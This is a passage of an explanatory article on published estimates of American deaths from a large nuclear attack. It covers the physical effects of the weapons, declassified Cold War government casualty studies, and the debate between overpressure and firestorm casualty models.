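# How many people would a large-scale nuclear attack on the United States kill? Published estimates and the effect of missile defence and shelter

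## What does an estimate of deaths from a nuclear attack count?

Since the 1950s, government agencies, universities and physicians' groups have tried to work out how many Americans a large nuclear attack would kill. Because no such attack has ever happened, they rely on evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the weapons tests of the 1950s, and what doctors know about burns and radiation sickness, along with assumptions about the attacker and the people attacked. Every published total is therefore an estimate of how many people would die within a given period if a given number of weapons exploded over a population with a given level of shelter.

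The Defense Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the intelligence agencies produced much of the official work. The Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory agency of Congress, made many of their figures public in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a report for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Published estimates range from under a million deaths for some "limited" attacks to about 165 million.

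### The direct causes of death

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton is 1,000 tons of TNT and a megaton is a million tons. Even one kiloton is a very large explosion, about the size of the ammonium nitrate blast in the port of Beirut in 2020, according to *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* (2022), a manual for emergency planners from FEMA, the federal disaster agency. Most writers now put the Hiroshima bomb at about 15 kilotons. Fetter (1990) put it at 13 kilotons and the number it killed at 70,000. The same paper put the average long-range warhead of its own time at roughly 500 kilotons. A one-megaton weapon releases more than sixty times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb but destroys less than sixty times the area, because the energy spreads upward as well as outward.

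About half the energy of an explosion in the lower atmosphere goes into blast, 35 percent into heat and 15 percent into radiation, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The direct causes of death are the blast, the heat and the fires it starts, the radiation of the explosion itself, and fallout.

Blast is a wave of compressed air with violent wind behind it. Analysts measure it as overpressure, the pressure above normal in pounds per square inch (psi). Very few people die from the pressure itself. The human body can withstand about 30 psi, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, but a typical house collapses at about 5 psi, and the winds that come with 2 or 3 psi can blow people out of a modern office building. Most blast deaths come from falling buildings and from collisions between people and debris, so the number of deaths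 depends on how buildings are constructed and even on people's posture. In a typical house, a person has an even chance of dying at 3.5 psi if standing and at 7 psi if lying down.

Heat from a nuclear explosion travels at the speed of light and arrives before the blast. On a clear day, a one-megaton explosion can cause third-degree burns, which destroy the skin, up to five miles away. Haze shortens the range of burns. Second-degree burns reach six miles when visibility is ten miles, but only 2.7 miles when visibility is two miles. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated burn deaths from a one-megaton explosion on Detroit with 1 percent of people in the line of sight of the fireball (a winter night) and with 25 percent (a summer weekend afternoon). Its estimates ranged from 1,000 to 190,000 deaths, depending on the weather and the share of people exposed.

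Heat also lights fires, and blast lights more of them by breaking furnaces, gas lines and electrical circuits. Separate fires can merge into a firestorm, a mass fire that draws in violent winds from all sides, as happened at Hamburg, Tokyo and Hiroshima. People in shelters inside a firestorm can die of heat or suffocation. The Office of Technology Assessment saw no basis for estimating how likely a firestorm would be after a nuclear explosion. Military planners tended to discount fire damage because it is hard to predict and they want to know how much destruction they can rely on.

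The explosion also gives off a burst of radiation within its first minute. Doctors and planners measure the dose in rem, a unit that allows for the biological harm radiation does. The Office of Technology Assessment put the LD50, the dose that kills half of the people who receive it, at 450 rem received within a short time. About 10 percent would die at 300 rem and 90 percent at 600, though the exact shape of the curve between those doses was unknown. Because the death rate rises so steeply, a modest error in the estimated dose can greatly change the estimated number of deaths. With large weapons, immediate radiation adds few deaths because the blast kills most of the people the radiation could kill. In a one-megaton ground explosion, 600 rem reaches 1.7 miles, while 5 psi of blast reaches 2.7. At one kiloton, the radiation reaches farther than the blast.

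Fallout kills more slowly than the other three effects. When the fireball touches the ground, it sweeps up thousands of tons of dirt and debris, which mix with the radioactive products of the explosion and fall back as dust. Local fallout lands within about a day, mostly downwind. Finer particles stay aloft longer and spread around the world, where they add to cancers over decades and hardly figure in estimates of direct deaths. A ground burst, which is an explosion at or near the surface, makes heavy local fallout. An air burst, high enough to keep the fireball clear of the ground, makes little, but it spreads moderate blast damage over a wider area and starts more fires. In the Detroit example, with the explosion on the ground, a wind from the northwest would put enough fallout on Cleveland to cause acute radiation sickness in people who neither left nor took good shelter.

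Unlike the other three, fallout gives most people some time to act, and it weakens quickly, to a tenth of its early intensity after seven hours and a hundredth after about two days. Anything heavy between a person and the dust helps. The protection factor of a building or shelter is the number by which it divides the dose that a person in the open would receive:

dose inside = dose outside ÷ protection factor

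An average home basement has a protection factor of 10, which means people inside receive a tenth of the radiation dose they would get in the open. If a week of fallout would give 4,000 rem in the open, nearly nine times the dose that kills half the people exposed (the LD50), people in the basement would get about 400 rem and still have close to an even chance of dying.

### Deaths, casualties and kinds of attack

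Fatalities are deaths, and casualties are deaths plus injuries. Buddemeier and Dillon (2009), of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, define casualties this way in their guidance on responding to a nuclear explosion. Readers and journalists often confuse the two terms. For a one-megaton ground burst on Detroit, the Office of Technology Assessment estimated about 220,000 dead and 420,000 injured, or some 640,000 casualties, of whom about a third are dead. The ratio depends on the targets. In the government studies, injuries about equalled deaths when the targets were nuclear forces, but made up only 20 to 40 percent of casualties when the attack also hit economic targets. The division between deaths and injuries is not firm, because many of the injured would die later.

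The meaning of "prompt" deaths also varies between estimates. In the narrow sense, these are deaths from blast, heat, fire and the radiation of the explosion itself, with fallout deaths counted separately. The Office of Technology Assessment used "prompt fatalities" more loosely to include deaths from fallout, which make up almost all of its prompt totals for attacks on nuclear forces.

A counterforce attack strikes nuclear forces and their command posts, and does not target cities as such. The National Academies also apply the term to attacks on other military bases and transport hubs, and note that strategists now regard the vocabulary as dated. Most counterforce targets are away from large cities. The other standard case is a large attack on both military and economic targets. The attacker need not be trying to kill civilians, but the attack still hits cities because factories and refineries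 are where people live. A deliberate attempt to kill as many people as possible would cause more deaths than this, but the Office of Technology Assessment was inconsistent about how many more. One chapter of its report gives perhaps 10 to 20 million, while the summary gives 20 to 30 million.

### What every estimate has to assume

To estimate the national death toll from these effects, an analyst has to specify how large the attack is, where people are, how well they are protected, how much of the attack a defence stops, how to convert physical effects into deaths, and when to stop counting.

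The size of an attack means the number and yields of the explosions and the split between ground and air bursts. Arsenals have changed so much that an old estimate of deaths may be based on an attack that is no longer possible. In a 1985 study, the National Research Council assumed 25,100 detonations in a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The National Academies assumed 2,000 in the largest of their 2025 scenarios, by which time both countries' stockpiles had fallen by about 90 percent since the Cold War. Both figures count detonations of both sides' weapons, not just those in the United States.

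An estimate of deaths depends on where it assumes people are. Studies in the 1970s generally used the 1970 census, which records where people sleep, but the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that there is never a moment when everybody in the country is at home. Downtown Detroit had about 15,000 residents in the census and more than 200,000 people on a working day, and an explosion during working hours would kill 130,000 more people than one outside them. Analysts can also assume that people have left the cities. Under crisis relocation, a plan of the 1970s and 1980s, city residents would have moved to the countryside before an attack, so a total that assumes the plan was carried out starts from a very different distribution of people. The United States has also gained more than 100 million people since the 1970 census. Many of the older totals were calculated from percentages of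 the population, and the same percentages would now mean more deaths.

Estimates of how many people shelter would protect depend partly on guesses about behaviour. Surveyors can count basements, but it is much harder to know whether people would reach them in time and stay there for days or weeks with enough water. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that there was "no good answer" to whether people would use the best available shelter. It thought it unreasonable to assume either that nobody would take shelter or that everyone would do so sensibly.

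Estimates account for missile defence through an interception rate, the share of incoming warheads that the defence is assumed to destroy. Leaving defence out is equivalent to assuming a rate of zero. Some studies include interception in a broader allowance. The 1985 study counted only half of the available weapons, to allow for weapons that were destroyed before launch, stopped by defences, faulty or held in reserve. It estimates that the result should be right to within a factor of two. The combined allowance does not show how many weapons defences were expected to stop.

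Estimates rely on medical and engineering evidence for the rule that links a weapon's effects to deaths. The crudest rule draws a circle at 5 psi and counts everyone inside as dead and everyone outside as alive, assuming that survivors inside roughly balance deaths outside. The MIT Press Reader's *The Devastating Effects of Nuclear Weapons* still uses this rule for general readers, and calls it a simplified picture. Fuller rules are of two kinds. An overpressure model applies Hiroshima's death rates wherever the blast pressure would be the same, while a conflagration model assumes that nearly everyone inside a very large fire zone dies. (Confusingly, the Office of Technology Assessment used "conflagration" for a fire that advances along a front, slowly enough for most people to escape, and called the deadlier kind a firestorm.) Fallout needs a separate rule, based on the LD50 and the protection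 factor.

Finally, an estimate counts only the deaths that occur before its cut-off date. The executive-branch studies that the Office of Technology Assessment summarised in 1979 stop at 30 days. That covers the blast deaths, most of the fatal burns and much of the radiation sickness. It may miss some radiation deaths, since radiation doctors commonly use the LD50/60, the dose that kills half of those exposed within 60 days. A 30-day study counts someone who dies of infected wounds in the sixth week as injured. Most indirect deaths, meaning later deaths from hunger, disease, exposure, lost medical care and changes in climate, also fall after the cut-off, and the agency thought they might run to tens of millions. The analysts stopped at 30 days because they could calculate doses and pressures but had no working method for estimating national recovery. According to the agency's summary, nobody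 had yet properly formulated the questions.

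## What did secret government estimates say during the Cold War?

The executive-branch studies that the Office of Technology Assessment summarised in 1979 followed three decades of secret work on the same question. Even then the public got only the summary, because the full review was classified SECRET. Historians know the earlier figures mainly through the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that presses agencies to declassify their records. *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), its main collection on the subject, covers the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small panel of the National Security Council that reported to the president each year on what a nuclear war would do to the people, forces and industry of both sides.

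### The Net Evaluation Subcommittee

In 1954 a forerunner of the subcommittee estimated the effects of a Soviet bomber attack in mid-1957. In one version, 9.6 million people in industrial areas died if nobody had left the cities, and 4.4 million if the residents had evacuated. Within three years the totals were several times higher, and much of the increase came from hydrogen bombs, one of which could destroy a large city and its surroundings. According to Burr (2023), a historian at the Archive, by the mid-1950s an attack was certain to kill scores of millions. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles did not believe officials when they first described this destruction to him in 1955, and they had to brief him again.

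The subcommittee's 1957 report described four versions of a Soviet attack in 1960. It put the American dead at 85 million, but at 46 million in the version where air defences were already at high readiness. Most Soviet weapons would still have come by bomber, which defenders could hope to shoot down.

More is public about the next year's estimate, because the government released much of its text in 2010. The National Security Council's *1958 Report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* (1958) describes a surprise Soviet attack in May 1961, in which 553 weapons with a total yield of 2,186 megatons explode in or near the continental United States. It estimates that 12 million people would die immediately and that 50 million, out of a population of 179 million, would be dead a year later, with another 9 million sick or injured. Radiation would cause most of the later casualties, and lethal fallout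 would cover half the country at its widest extent. The staff concluded that fallout would more than double the casualties from blast, heat and direct radiation, and that a national shelter programme could reduce them significantly.

Even the 50 million leaves out later deaths from cancer. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, expected nearly 2 million cases of leukaemia and 2.6 to 5.2 million cases of bone cancer among the 130 million survivors, and the staff listed these separately. It is less clear how far the staff counted deaths from hunger and exposure. They wrote that where housing and food supplies were lost, "the population also perished". The National Security Archive takes this to mean that people died from lack of food and shelter. But in the matching passage on the Soviet Union, the staff treated losses of food and housing as no great problem, because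 the population had shrunk even more. So they may have meant only that the same explosions destroyed the houses and killed the people living in them.

The staff played one Soviet war plan against one American plan, once, and admitted that any evaluation three years ahead was "necessarily speculative". Other official studies were much larger. A letter from the 1960s in the State Department's published records describes a study of general war that drew on some twenty-seven other agencies and took more than 4,000 hours of computing. More computing could not have corrected a wrong assumption about Soviet forces, however, and the 1958 report made a large one. The staff assumed that the Soviet Union would have some 500 intercontinental missiles to fire in 1961, and that 234 of their warheads would explode on American targets. The Soviet Union had four such missiles according to the State Department's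 *A Study of US-Soviet Military Relationships 1957-1976* (1967), or ten according to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation. The error mattered less than its size suggests, because the missiles delivered only 187 of the 2,186 megatons in the calculation. Bombers delivered most of the rest, even though the staff assumed that defences would destroy about 61 percent of those that reached American radar cover.

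The next few reports gave roughly similar totals. The 1959 report estimated that an attack in 1962 would kill 60 million Americans within a year, over half of them through radiation, even though the scenario assumed American forces had been on high alert for 48 hours. Some press accounts attribute the 60 million figure to the 1958 report. The 1961 report estimated that a surprise attack in the autumn of 1963 would kill between 48 and 71 million. President Kennedy heard that estimate at a meeting on 20 July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. He remarked to his secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race," possibly as he left that meeting.

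These figures can't be read as a trend, because the staff imagined a different war each year. The estimates did show the United States losing its advantage over the Soviet Union. In 1958 the subcommittee expected "the balance of strength" to favour the United States after the war, and as late as 1962 it still saw an American advantage. The National Security Council's *Oral Presentation* (1963) reported war games for each year from 1964 to 1968, some starting with an American attack and others with a Soviet one. Both countries suffered very severe damage and high casualties, whichever struck first. Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a stalemate.

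### The Pentagon's figures for a war in 1966

*Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) is a preliminary table, dated 17 February 1962, from the Office of the Secretary of Defense under Robert McNamara. It varies one assumption at a time. A Soviet first strike on both military and urban-industrial targets kills 75 million Americans. A strike on military targets alone kills 56 million with ground bursts, or 25 million if the Soviet Union uses air bursts against the unprotected targets. Both lower estimates assume only military targets, so most of the difference between them presumably comes from local fallout.

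Fifteen minutes of warning for the United States did not change any of these American totals, but it raised the Soviet ones because more American weapons would escape before the attack arrived. The highest American figure in the table, 85 million, is for a war that the United States starts, in which the Soviet Union receives usable warning and retaliates only against cities. Without that warning, the same retaliation kills 62 million Americans.

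All these numbers are based on the assumption that about 80 percent of Americans have improvised some protection against fallout. According to a note under the table, casualties would be 50 to 80 percent higher without that protection, depending on the type of attack. The shelter assumption is therefore about as important as the choice of targets, but the table gives no reason to think that 80 percent of people would manage to protect themselves.

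### Soviet missiles and the rise towards 100 million

Estimates of American deaths rose steeply in the second half of the 1960s. Burr cites a 1967 interagency report that put American deaths from a Soviet pre-emptive attack at 48 million for 1964 and 91 million for 1968. The number of Soviet intercontinental missiles multiplied between those years. Estimated Soviet deaths from an American retaliatory attack on cities rose only from 77 million in 1964 to 81 million in 1967, because the United States already had a large force in 1964.

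The State Department study of December 1967 found an even sharper rise for a Soviet second strike, meaning retaliation with the weapons that survived an American attack. It estimated that such a strike could have killed 25 to 35 million Americans in early 1965 and could kill 80 to 100 million by the time of the study. The protection of the missiles mattered as well as their number. In mid-1964 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 intercontinental missiles, two-thirds of them on "soft" sites that a nearby explosion would wreck, so an American first strike could have destroyed many of them on the ground. By 1969 it had more than 900 launchers in hardened sites, and a large force would survive to retaliate. The State Department staff warned readers to treat categorical statements about the strategic balance, "including our own", with considerable scepticism.

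Two years later, the Nixon administration was preparing for talks with Moscow on limiting strategic weapons. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *NSSM-28 Report* (1969), written by a group from several departments, estimated that 100 million Americans and 120 million Soviet citizens would die if the Soviet Union struck first in 1970. If the United States struck first and the Soviet Union retaliated, 110 million Americans and 100 million Soviet citizens would die. The report assumed that whichever side attacked first would use its bombers and part of its missile force on cities, but cautioned that neither country would necessarily do so.

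These totals were probably too low for the attack they described. Burr quotes an acknowledgement in a 1969 study for the arms talks, most likely this one, that it underestimated deaths. It counted blast but left out radiation and mass fires, and radiation had accounted for most of the casualties in the 1958 report. Comparing the 1958 total of 50 million with the 1969 total of 100 million therefore understates how much worse the threat had become. The National Security Archive's *Long-Classified U.S. Estimates of Nuclear War Casualties During the Cold War* (2022) describes such underestimates as a regular feature of the secret studies. Planners had long used blast as their chief measure of destruction. The 1958 staff, however, raised their total by crediting the Soviet Union with far more missiles than it had.

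### The 1982 briefing for President Reagan

Ronald Reagan received his first full briefing on the American nuclear war plan on 26 February 1982. His briefers planned to tell him that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans if the country had no civil defence, according to the briefing outline published in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*.

That is fewer than the 1969 study gave, although the Soviet Union had far more warheads by 1982, and it is less than half of the highest published estimates. Different assumptions probably explain the gap, but the attack behind the figure is not public. The Archive could not tell from the outline whether anyone was going to brief Reagan on the effects of nuclear weapons. It thought that any estimate he heard could well have been much too low, because planners habitually counted only blast. A command exercise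 that began three days after the briefing included a Soviet attack of 5,000 megatons, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report from the time. The government still withholds the scenario.

### How officials used the numbers

After hearing the 1958 report, President Eisenhower asked for a study of which Soviet targets the United States should threaten to deter an attack. That study led to the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, the unified plan for nuclear war, which he approved in late 1960. The 1957 and 1958 reports also both recommended fallout shelters and a system to stop ballistic missiles.

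McNamara used a casualty estimate in 1962 to argue against a weapons programme. The Air Force wanted a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. McNamara told Kennedy that in a war in 1968 such a strike would still leave about 100 Soviet missiles, which could kill roughly 50 million Americans "even with fallout protection". He did not regard that as an acceptable level of damage, and Kennedy let his recommendation stand. (His later tables on missile defence belong to the debate over whether to build one.)

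By the end of the 1960s officials were using deaths as a measure of stability. In the 1969 study each side would lose about as many people whether it struck first or second, so neither had much reason to strike first in a crisis. By the same reasoning, a defence that sharply cut one country's deaths from retaliation would be destabilising, because the other would fear losing its deterrent. Officials also set a minimum share of the Soviet population that American forces had to be able to kill in retaliation. The State Department recorded that this minimum fell from 40 percent in 1961–62 to 20 percent in 1967, which shows how much it depended on judgement.

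The high death estimates also led some presidents to look for smaller options. Richard Nixon sought alternatives to all-out attack, and in 1974 he issued a directive calling for plans that would limit the destruction. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) describes that search. The 80 million are people an American attack would have killed, and the figure matches the American deaths in Reagan's briefing only by coincidence. The options that military planners drew up into the 1980s still required large numbers of weapons. Burr found it unclear whether anyone estimated the casualties from the smaller attacks that planners finally produced late in that decade.

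### What remains secret

For years the government concealed both the existence of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee and its findings. Forty-four people attended Kennedy's briefing on the 1961 report, and he ordered them not to reveal even the subject of the meeting. Word of it reached *Look* magazine anyway, and only 11 people came to the following year's briefing. McNamara persuaded President Johnson to abolish the subcommittee at the end of 1964, arguing that Pentagon offices now did the work better. A former member of its staff thought that McNamara also resented a rival source of military advice to the White House. Historians learned of the subcommittee only in the 1980s and 1990s, as presidential libraries began to open their files.

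The National Security Archive requested only the summaries of the 1957 to 1963 reports, and its requests and appeals took more than twelve years. When it published the summaries in 2014, the government had not yet released any of the annual reports in full. The Defense Department had completely denied a 2001 request for reports from the Eisenhower years. Many of the summaries are missing passages, including part of the 1961 conclusions, so the full reports may contain worse figures than those made public.

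Burr wrote in January 2023 that casualty estimates from the 1980s onwards were unavailable, with rare exceptions such as the Reagan outline, and that the Defense Department had also refused to release some from the 1960s and 1970s. In 2013 the Obama administration began to apply the international rules of war to nuclear targeting, including the rule that harm to civilians must be proportionate. Following that rule would seem to require some estimate of civilian deaths, but Burr could not establish whether anyone had made one, or whether the government still produces such estimates.

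## How do models turn explosions into deaths, and why does fire matter?

Burr attributed many of the low totals in the secret studies to planners' habit of measuring destruction by blast. Official estimates of the combined deaths from blast, burns and fire have relied almost entirely on the overpressure model. In the mid-1980s, a few physicists outside the government argued that this model could miss more than half of the deaths large weapons would cause, because it does not account for fires much bigger than the one at Hiroshima.

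### The overpressure model

Doctors who surveyed Hiroshima after the war worked out the shares of people killed and injured at each distance from the point beneath the explosion. *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel, 1986), a Princeton study, explains how analysts apply those figures to a larger weapon. They first calculate the peak blast pressure at each distance in Hiroshima, which converts death rates by distance into death rates by pressure. They then calculate how far from the larger weapon each pressure would occur, apply the matching death rate to the people who live at that distance, usually according to the census, and add up the results.

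Theodore Postol's *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas* (1986) gives an example of how the overpressure model works. At Hiroshima, the pressure just under a mile from the centre was about 5 psi, and about 30 percent of the people there died. A one-megaton air burst would produce 5 psi about four miles out, so under the model about 30 percent of the people there would also die.

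The government's rules give nearly the same death toll as the Hiroshima death rates converted by blast pressure. Postol applied the Hiroshima rates and the Office of Technology Assessment's rates, which resemble the Defense Department's, to the same hypothetical attack, and the totals agreed to within a few percent.

Daugherty and colleagues thought pressure was a natural choice. In Hiroshima, the chances of blast injury and of burns fell with distance in much the same way, and in most cases nobody knew which had killed a particular person. Because analysts could not separate the two causes, they could use either as the measure, and pressure is easy to calculate for a weapon of any size. They also had no good alternative for a long time. The physicist Peter Zimmerman wrote in *Whole World on Fire* (2005), his review of a book on mass fires, that reliable calculations of such fires did not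 appear until the 1980s.

The overpressure model does count some deaths from fire, because its death rates come from Hiroshima and include people who died in the flames there. But it makes the questionable assumption that burns and fire kill in the same proportion to blast whatever the size of the weapon. It also carries over the conditions in Hiroshima on the morning of the bombing, including the houses, the weather and the number of people outdoors. Its results depend too on the estimated strength of the Hiroshima bomb. A higher estimate means that people there survived stronger blast than analysts had thought, which lowers the number of deaths the model gives for any other weapon.

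### Postol's argument about very large fires

Postol, who had advised the chief of naval operations on nuclear weapons, presented his paper at an Institute of Medicine symposium in September 1985. His argument begins with the different ways in which blast and heat spread. The energy of the blast fills a volume of air, while heat radiates outward through the surface of an ever larger sphere. If ∝ means "grows in proportion to", then:

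distance at which a given blast pressure occurs ∝ yield^(1/3)

distance at which a given amount of heat arrives ∝ yield^(1/2)

An eightfold increase in yield therefore doubles the distance at which a given blast pressure occurs, while a fourfold increase is enough to double the distance for a given amount of heat, though haze and cloud reduce the second effect. Where the blast pressure in Hiroshima was 5 psi, each square centimetre received about 12 or 13 calories of heat. At the 5 psi distance from a one-megaton air burst on a clear day, each square centimetre would receive about 45 calories, enough to ignite almost any household material in view of the fireball. The overpressure model assigns the same death rate to both places.

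Postol then estimated the area over which fires would start at about the same time. For a one-megaton air burst in good visibility, he used a radius of about 7.5 miles. That circle covers about 175 square miles, about 40 times the area that burned at Hiroshima. At that distance the blast pressure would be only about 2 psi, which would wreck interior walls but kill few people directly. He called the outer limit highly speculative.

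Postol expected the fires to merge into what he called a superfire, a firestorm far larger than any in the Second World War. He relied on computer models of fires with a 7.5-mile radius. In these models, the average air temperature was above the boiling point of water throughout the burning area, even in a lightly built-up western American city. Average winds were 35 to 40 miles an hour in that type of city and close to 60 in a dense eastern one. A person at rest dies after several hours in air much above 130 to 140°F, and sooner when frightened or running. Carbon monoxide and smoke would add to the danger.

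Shelters would protect people less from fire than from fallout. German medical teams blamed carbon monoxide, which had often seeped into shelters, for as many as 80 percent of the casualties in the big incendiary raids of the Second World War. Postol warned that such percentages could mislead, because people who escaped the gas might have died of heat instead. In Hamburg the rubble stayed so hot that rescuers could not enter the main burned area for two days.

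The most useful evidence for the claim that people could not escape comes from comparing Tokyo and Hiroshima. By the figures Postol used, the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 84,000 people, and the Hiroshima bomb killed between 70,000 and 80,000. But nearly 16 square miles of Tokyo burned, against 4.4 in Hiroshima, and more people lived in the burned area. Postol argues that many people escaped in Tokyo because the fire took much longer to develop and the streets stayed passable. At Hiroshima the explosion lit fires, knocked down buildings, blocked streets and cut off water over the whole area almost at once. A larger weapon would do the same over a larger area, and people near the middle would have to travel several miles to escape.

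There is less evidence on how many people inside a firestorm die. Postol inferred from the physics that everyone does. He found no clear data on survival rates within the Hamburg fire zone, although Hamburg is the best documented case. Thousands of people were rescued from the city, and hundreds of thousands may have left the area in the early stages. Brode and Small (1986), in *A Review of the Physics of Large Urban Fires*, estimated that wartime firestorms often killed more than 5 percent of the population at risk, while lesser fires seldom killed 1 percent. They probably counted people who lived outside the burned districts, so their estimate does not refute Postol's inference, but it does not support it either.

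### The conflagration model

Daugherty and colleagues turned this argument into a casualty model, published in the same volume as Postol's paper. The model divides the land around an explosion into an inner fire zone, an outer fire zone and the area beyond the fire.

In the inner zone everyone dies, because separate fires merge before people can leave. The outer zone is a band about 1.2 miles wide along the edge of the fire, where 50 percent die and 33 percent are severely injured. Those are roughly the average rates within the burned-out part of Hiroshima, which had a radius of about 1.2 miles. Beyond the fire, the model goes back to estimating casualties from blast pressure, using the rates that surveyors found outside the burned area of Hiroshima.

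The estimated death toll depends heavily on the radius of the fire. For a one-megaton air burst, Daugherty and colleagues used a minimum radius of 5 miles, a middle value of 7.5 miles and a maximum of a little over 9 miles. The minimum assumes that fire, like blast damage, extends out to the same blast pressure whatever the size of the explosion.

Postol himself used a cruder rule, in which everyone within 6 to 8 miles dies and the fire kills nobody farther out. He argued that a finer rule would be pointless while the size of the fire was so uncertain. If people are spread evenly, a fire that kills everyone within 7.5 miles causes about as many deaths as one that kills half the people within 10.5 miles, so overstating how deadly a fire is can cancel out understating its reach.

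Both papers considered a hypothetical attack in which a single one-megaton weapon explodes in the air over each of the 100 largest American urban areas. Postol stressed that this was a reference case and that he did not regard it as a likely attack. It suits a comparison of models because no two explosions affect the same people. Daugherty and colleagues used 1980 census data, so their results strictly apply to an attack at night. Postol published the following estimates for this attack and for one on 101 important military factories:

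| Targets and casualty rule | Deaths | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, overpressure model | 14–15 million | 22–23 million |
| Cities, fire kills only those whom the blast has injured | 27–33 million | not given |
| Cities, fire kills everyone in its zone | 36–56 million | 3–11 million |
| Factories, fire kills everyone in its zone | 25–37 million | 2–7 million |

Including fire in the model increases deaths and reduces injuries, because people in the fire zone whom the overpressure model counts as injured die instead. Many people there whom the blast would not have hurt also die. Similarly, incendiary raids in the Second World War killed far more people per person injured than high-explosive raids did.

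The choice of model can affect an argument about policy. If fire kills everyone in its zone, an attack on factories causes more deaths than the overpressure model gives for an attack on city centres. Most of the factories are in large urban areas, so avoiding city centres does not spare many people. Daugherty and colleagues found that even 100 weapons aimed only at nuclear forces and their command posts could kill more than 10 million people. Across the three sets of targets, their conflagration model gave 1.5 to 4.1 times as many deaths as the overpressure model. They thought the conflagration model plausible enough to conclude that earlier estimates of blast and burn deaths were "probably low by a large factor".

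Smaller weapons narrow the gap. Postol repeated the factory calculation with 500-kiloton weapons and got 23 million deaths. With 100-kiloton weapons he got about 8 million, but he trusted that figure less because the fire would reach only about 2.8 miles, giving many people without serious injuries some chance of escape. All the estimates in the table assume weapons about twice as powerful as the average long-range warhead of 1990.

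The choice of model hardly matters for a very large attack. Daugherty and colleagues wrote that if thousands of megatons fell on the American population or economy, blast and burns would kill nearly the whole urban population under either model. Fallout would kill much of the rural population, and hunger and disease most of the rest. This does not hold for every attack of that size, since the 1958 report estimated only 12 million immediate deaths from more than 2,000 megatons. But it explains why the way a model treats fire can multiply the lower estimates while barely changing the highest. The choice of model matters most when few weapons explode, including when a defence has stopped most of them.

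### How far would the fire reach?

Brode and Small worked at the Pacific-Sierra Research Corporation and had produced many of the fire calculations that Postol used. They agreed with him that intense and widespread fires "appear inevitable" after a nuclear attack on urban areas, and that fire might damage a larger area than blast. But they were much less definite about how far any particular fire would reach.

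They assigned ranges to the main uncertain factors, rather than choosing one set of conditions, and combined them statistically for a generic city. For a one-megaton explosion, the average distance at which a building has an even chance of fire damage was about 7 miles, close to the radius that Postol chose. The distance could be greater or, in some circumstances, much smaller. For 50 kilotons, 95 percent of the outcomes lay between 2 and 6 miles. They accepted that it might be prudent to plan for the worst case, but added that smaller values "may be equally probable".

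An earlier study by Brode and Small gave a radius of about 2.5 to 8.7 miles for a one-megaton air burst over a city. Daugherty and colleagues discarded the lower end of that range because it applied to very strong reinforced concrete buildings, which are rare in ordinary American neighbourhoods. They then set their own maximum slightly above Brode and Small's. The first decision is reasonable, but together the two raise the estimate of deaths. Postol estimates that a 10 to 15 percent change in the radius changes the number of deaths by 20 to 30 percent. The step from fire damage to death adds further uncertainty, because people in a building with an even chance of burning will not necessarily die.

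Weather can reduce or increase the area that burns. Cloud or fog between the fireball and the ground would shorten the reach of its heat, though it would do little to prevent the fires that the blast starts. Snow cover or a high layer of cloud could reflect extra light into buildings, and Postol thought this might extend the fire to between 9 and 10.5 miles. Rain may matter less than expected, because most of what burns in a city is indoors and dry. The Dresden firestorm of February 1945 happened with snow on the ground.

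Fuel and buildings are harder to judge. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment reported a view that firestorms were unlikely in American cities because the cities had too little flammable material for their area. The National Academies list four conditions for a firestorm, drawn from studies of wartime fires: at least about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, fires in half the buildings at once, wind below about 8 miles an hour and a burning area of at least half a square mile. A 1991 survey put the average fuel load in American cities at 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre, well under the threshold, but industrial districts were just above it at 44.

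If that threshold is right, Postol's superfire would not form over most of an American metropolitan area. But the figure of about 40 kilograms comes from Hiroshima, which had the least fuel of the firestorm cities for which researchers had estimates. A firestorm can form with that much fuel, but one might also form with less. Postol answered the objection about low fuel by arguing that a fire over a very large area could produce extreme heat and wind even in a sprawling, lightly built city. His evidence was computer models, since nobody has ever seen a fire of that size. Estimates of the fuel also vary. The 1991 survey gave 13 kilograms for residential land, while a 2021 method that the National Academies also describe gave 46.

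The National Academies' 2025 report is mainly about smoke and climate, but its account of how fires start and spread is also relevant to estimating deaths. Many climate studies assume that every explosion causes a mass fire, which the committee judged "unlikely". It described several ways in which the burned area might be smaller than simple formulas suggest. The standard formulas for heat assume flat, open ground, but in a simulation of a 10-kiloton explosion in San Francisco, buildings shaded much of the area from the fireball. The blast wave can blow out flames started by the heat, although it may leave smouldering material. Collapsed buildings can bury fuel under rubble, which may cut the early fires by 30 to 40 percent in some cases.

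The same report also gives reasons to expect more fire. Blast damage probably started more than half of the fires at Hiroshima, and shade from buildings would not prevent such fires. Burst pipes could restart fires that had gone out. Firefighters would be of little help if Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a guide, because the explosions there destroyed most of the equipment and killed many of the crews.

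Hiroshima and Nagasaki also show that the area burned depends on local conditions as well as yield. The Hiroshima fire covered 4.4 square miles, about four times the area burned at Nagasaki, even though the Nagasaki bomb was more powerful. Researchers usually attribute the difference to terrain, building density and weather.

The committee concluded that existing models of fire ignition and spread lack the detail to predict how an American city would burn, and it recommended that federal agencies fund better ones. It also noted that a fire with a moving front can develop more easily than a firestorm. The injured are the least able to escape such a fire, so Postol's middle estimate of 27 to 33 million deaths comes closest to that outcome. For large weapons over dense cities on a clear day, the evidence supports an estimate above the overpressure model's 14 to 15 million. The top of the range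 requires a fire that is both very wide and almost impossible to survive.

### Why planners left fire out

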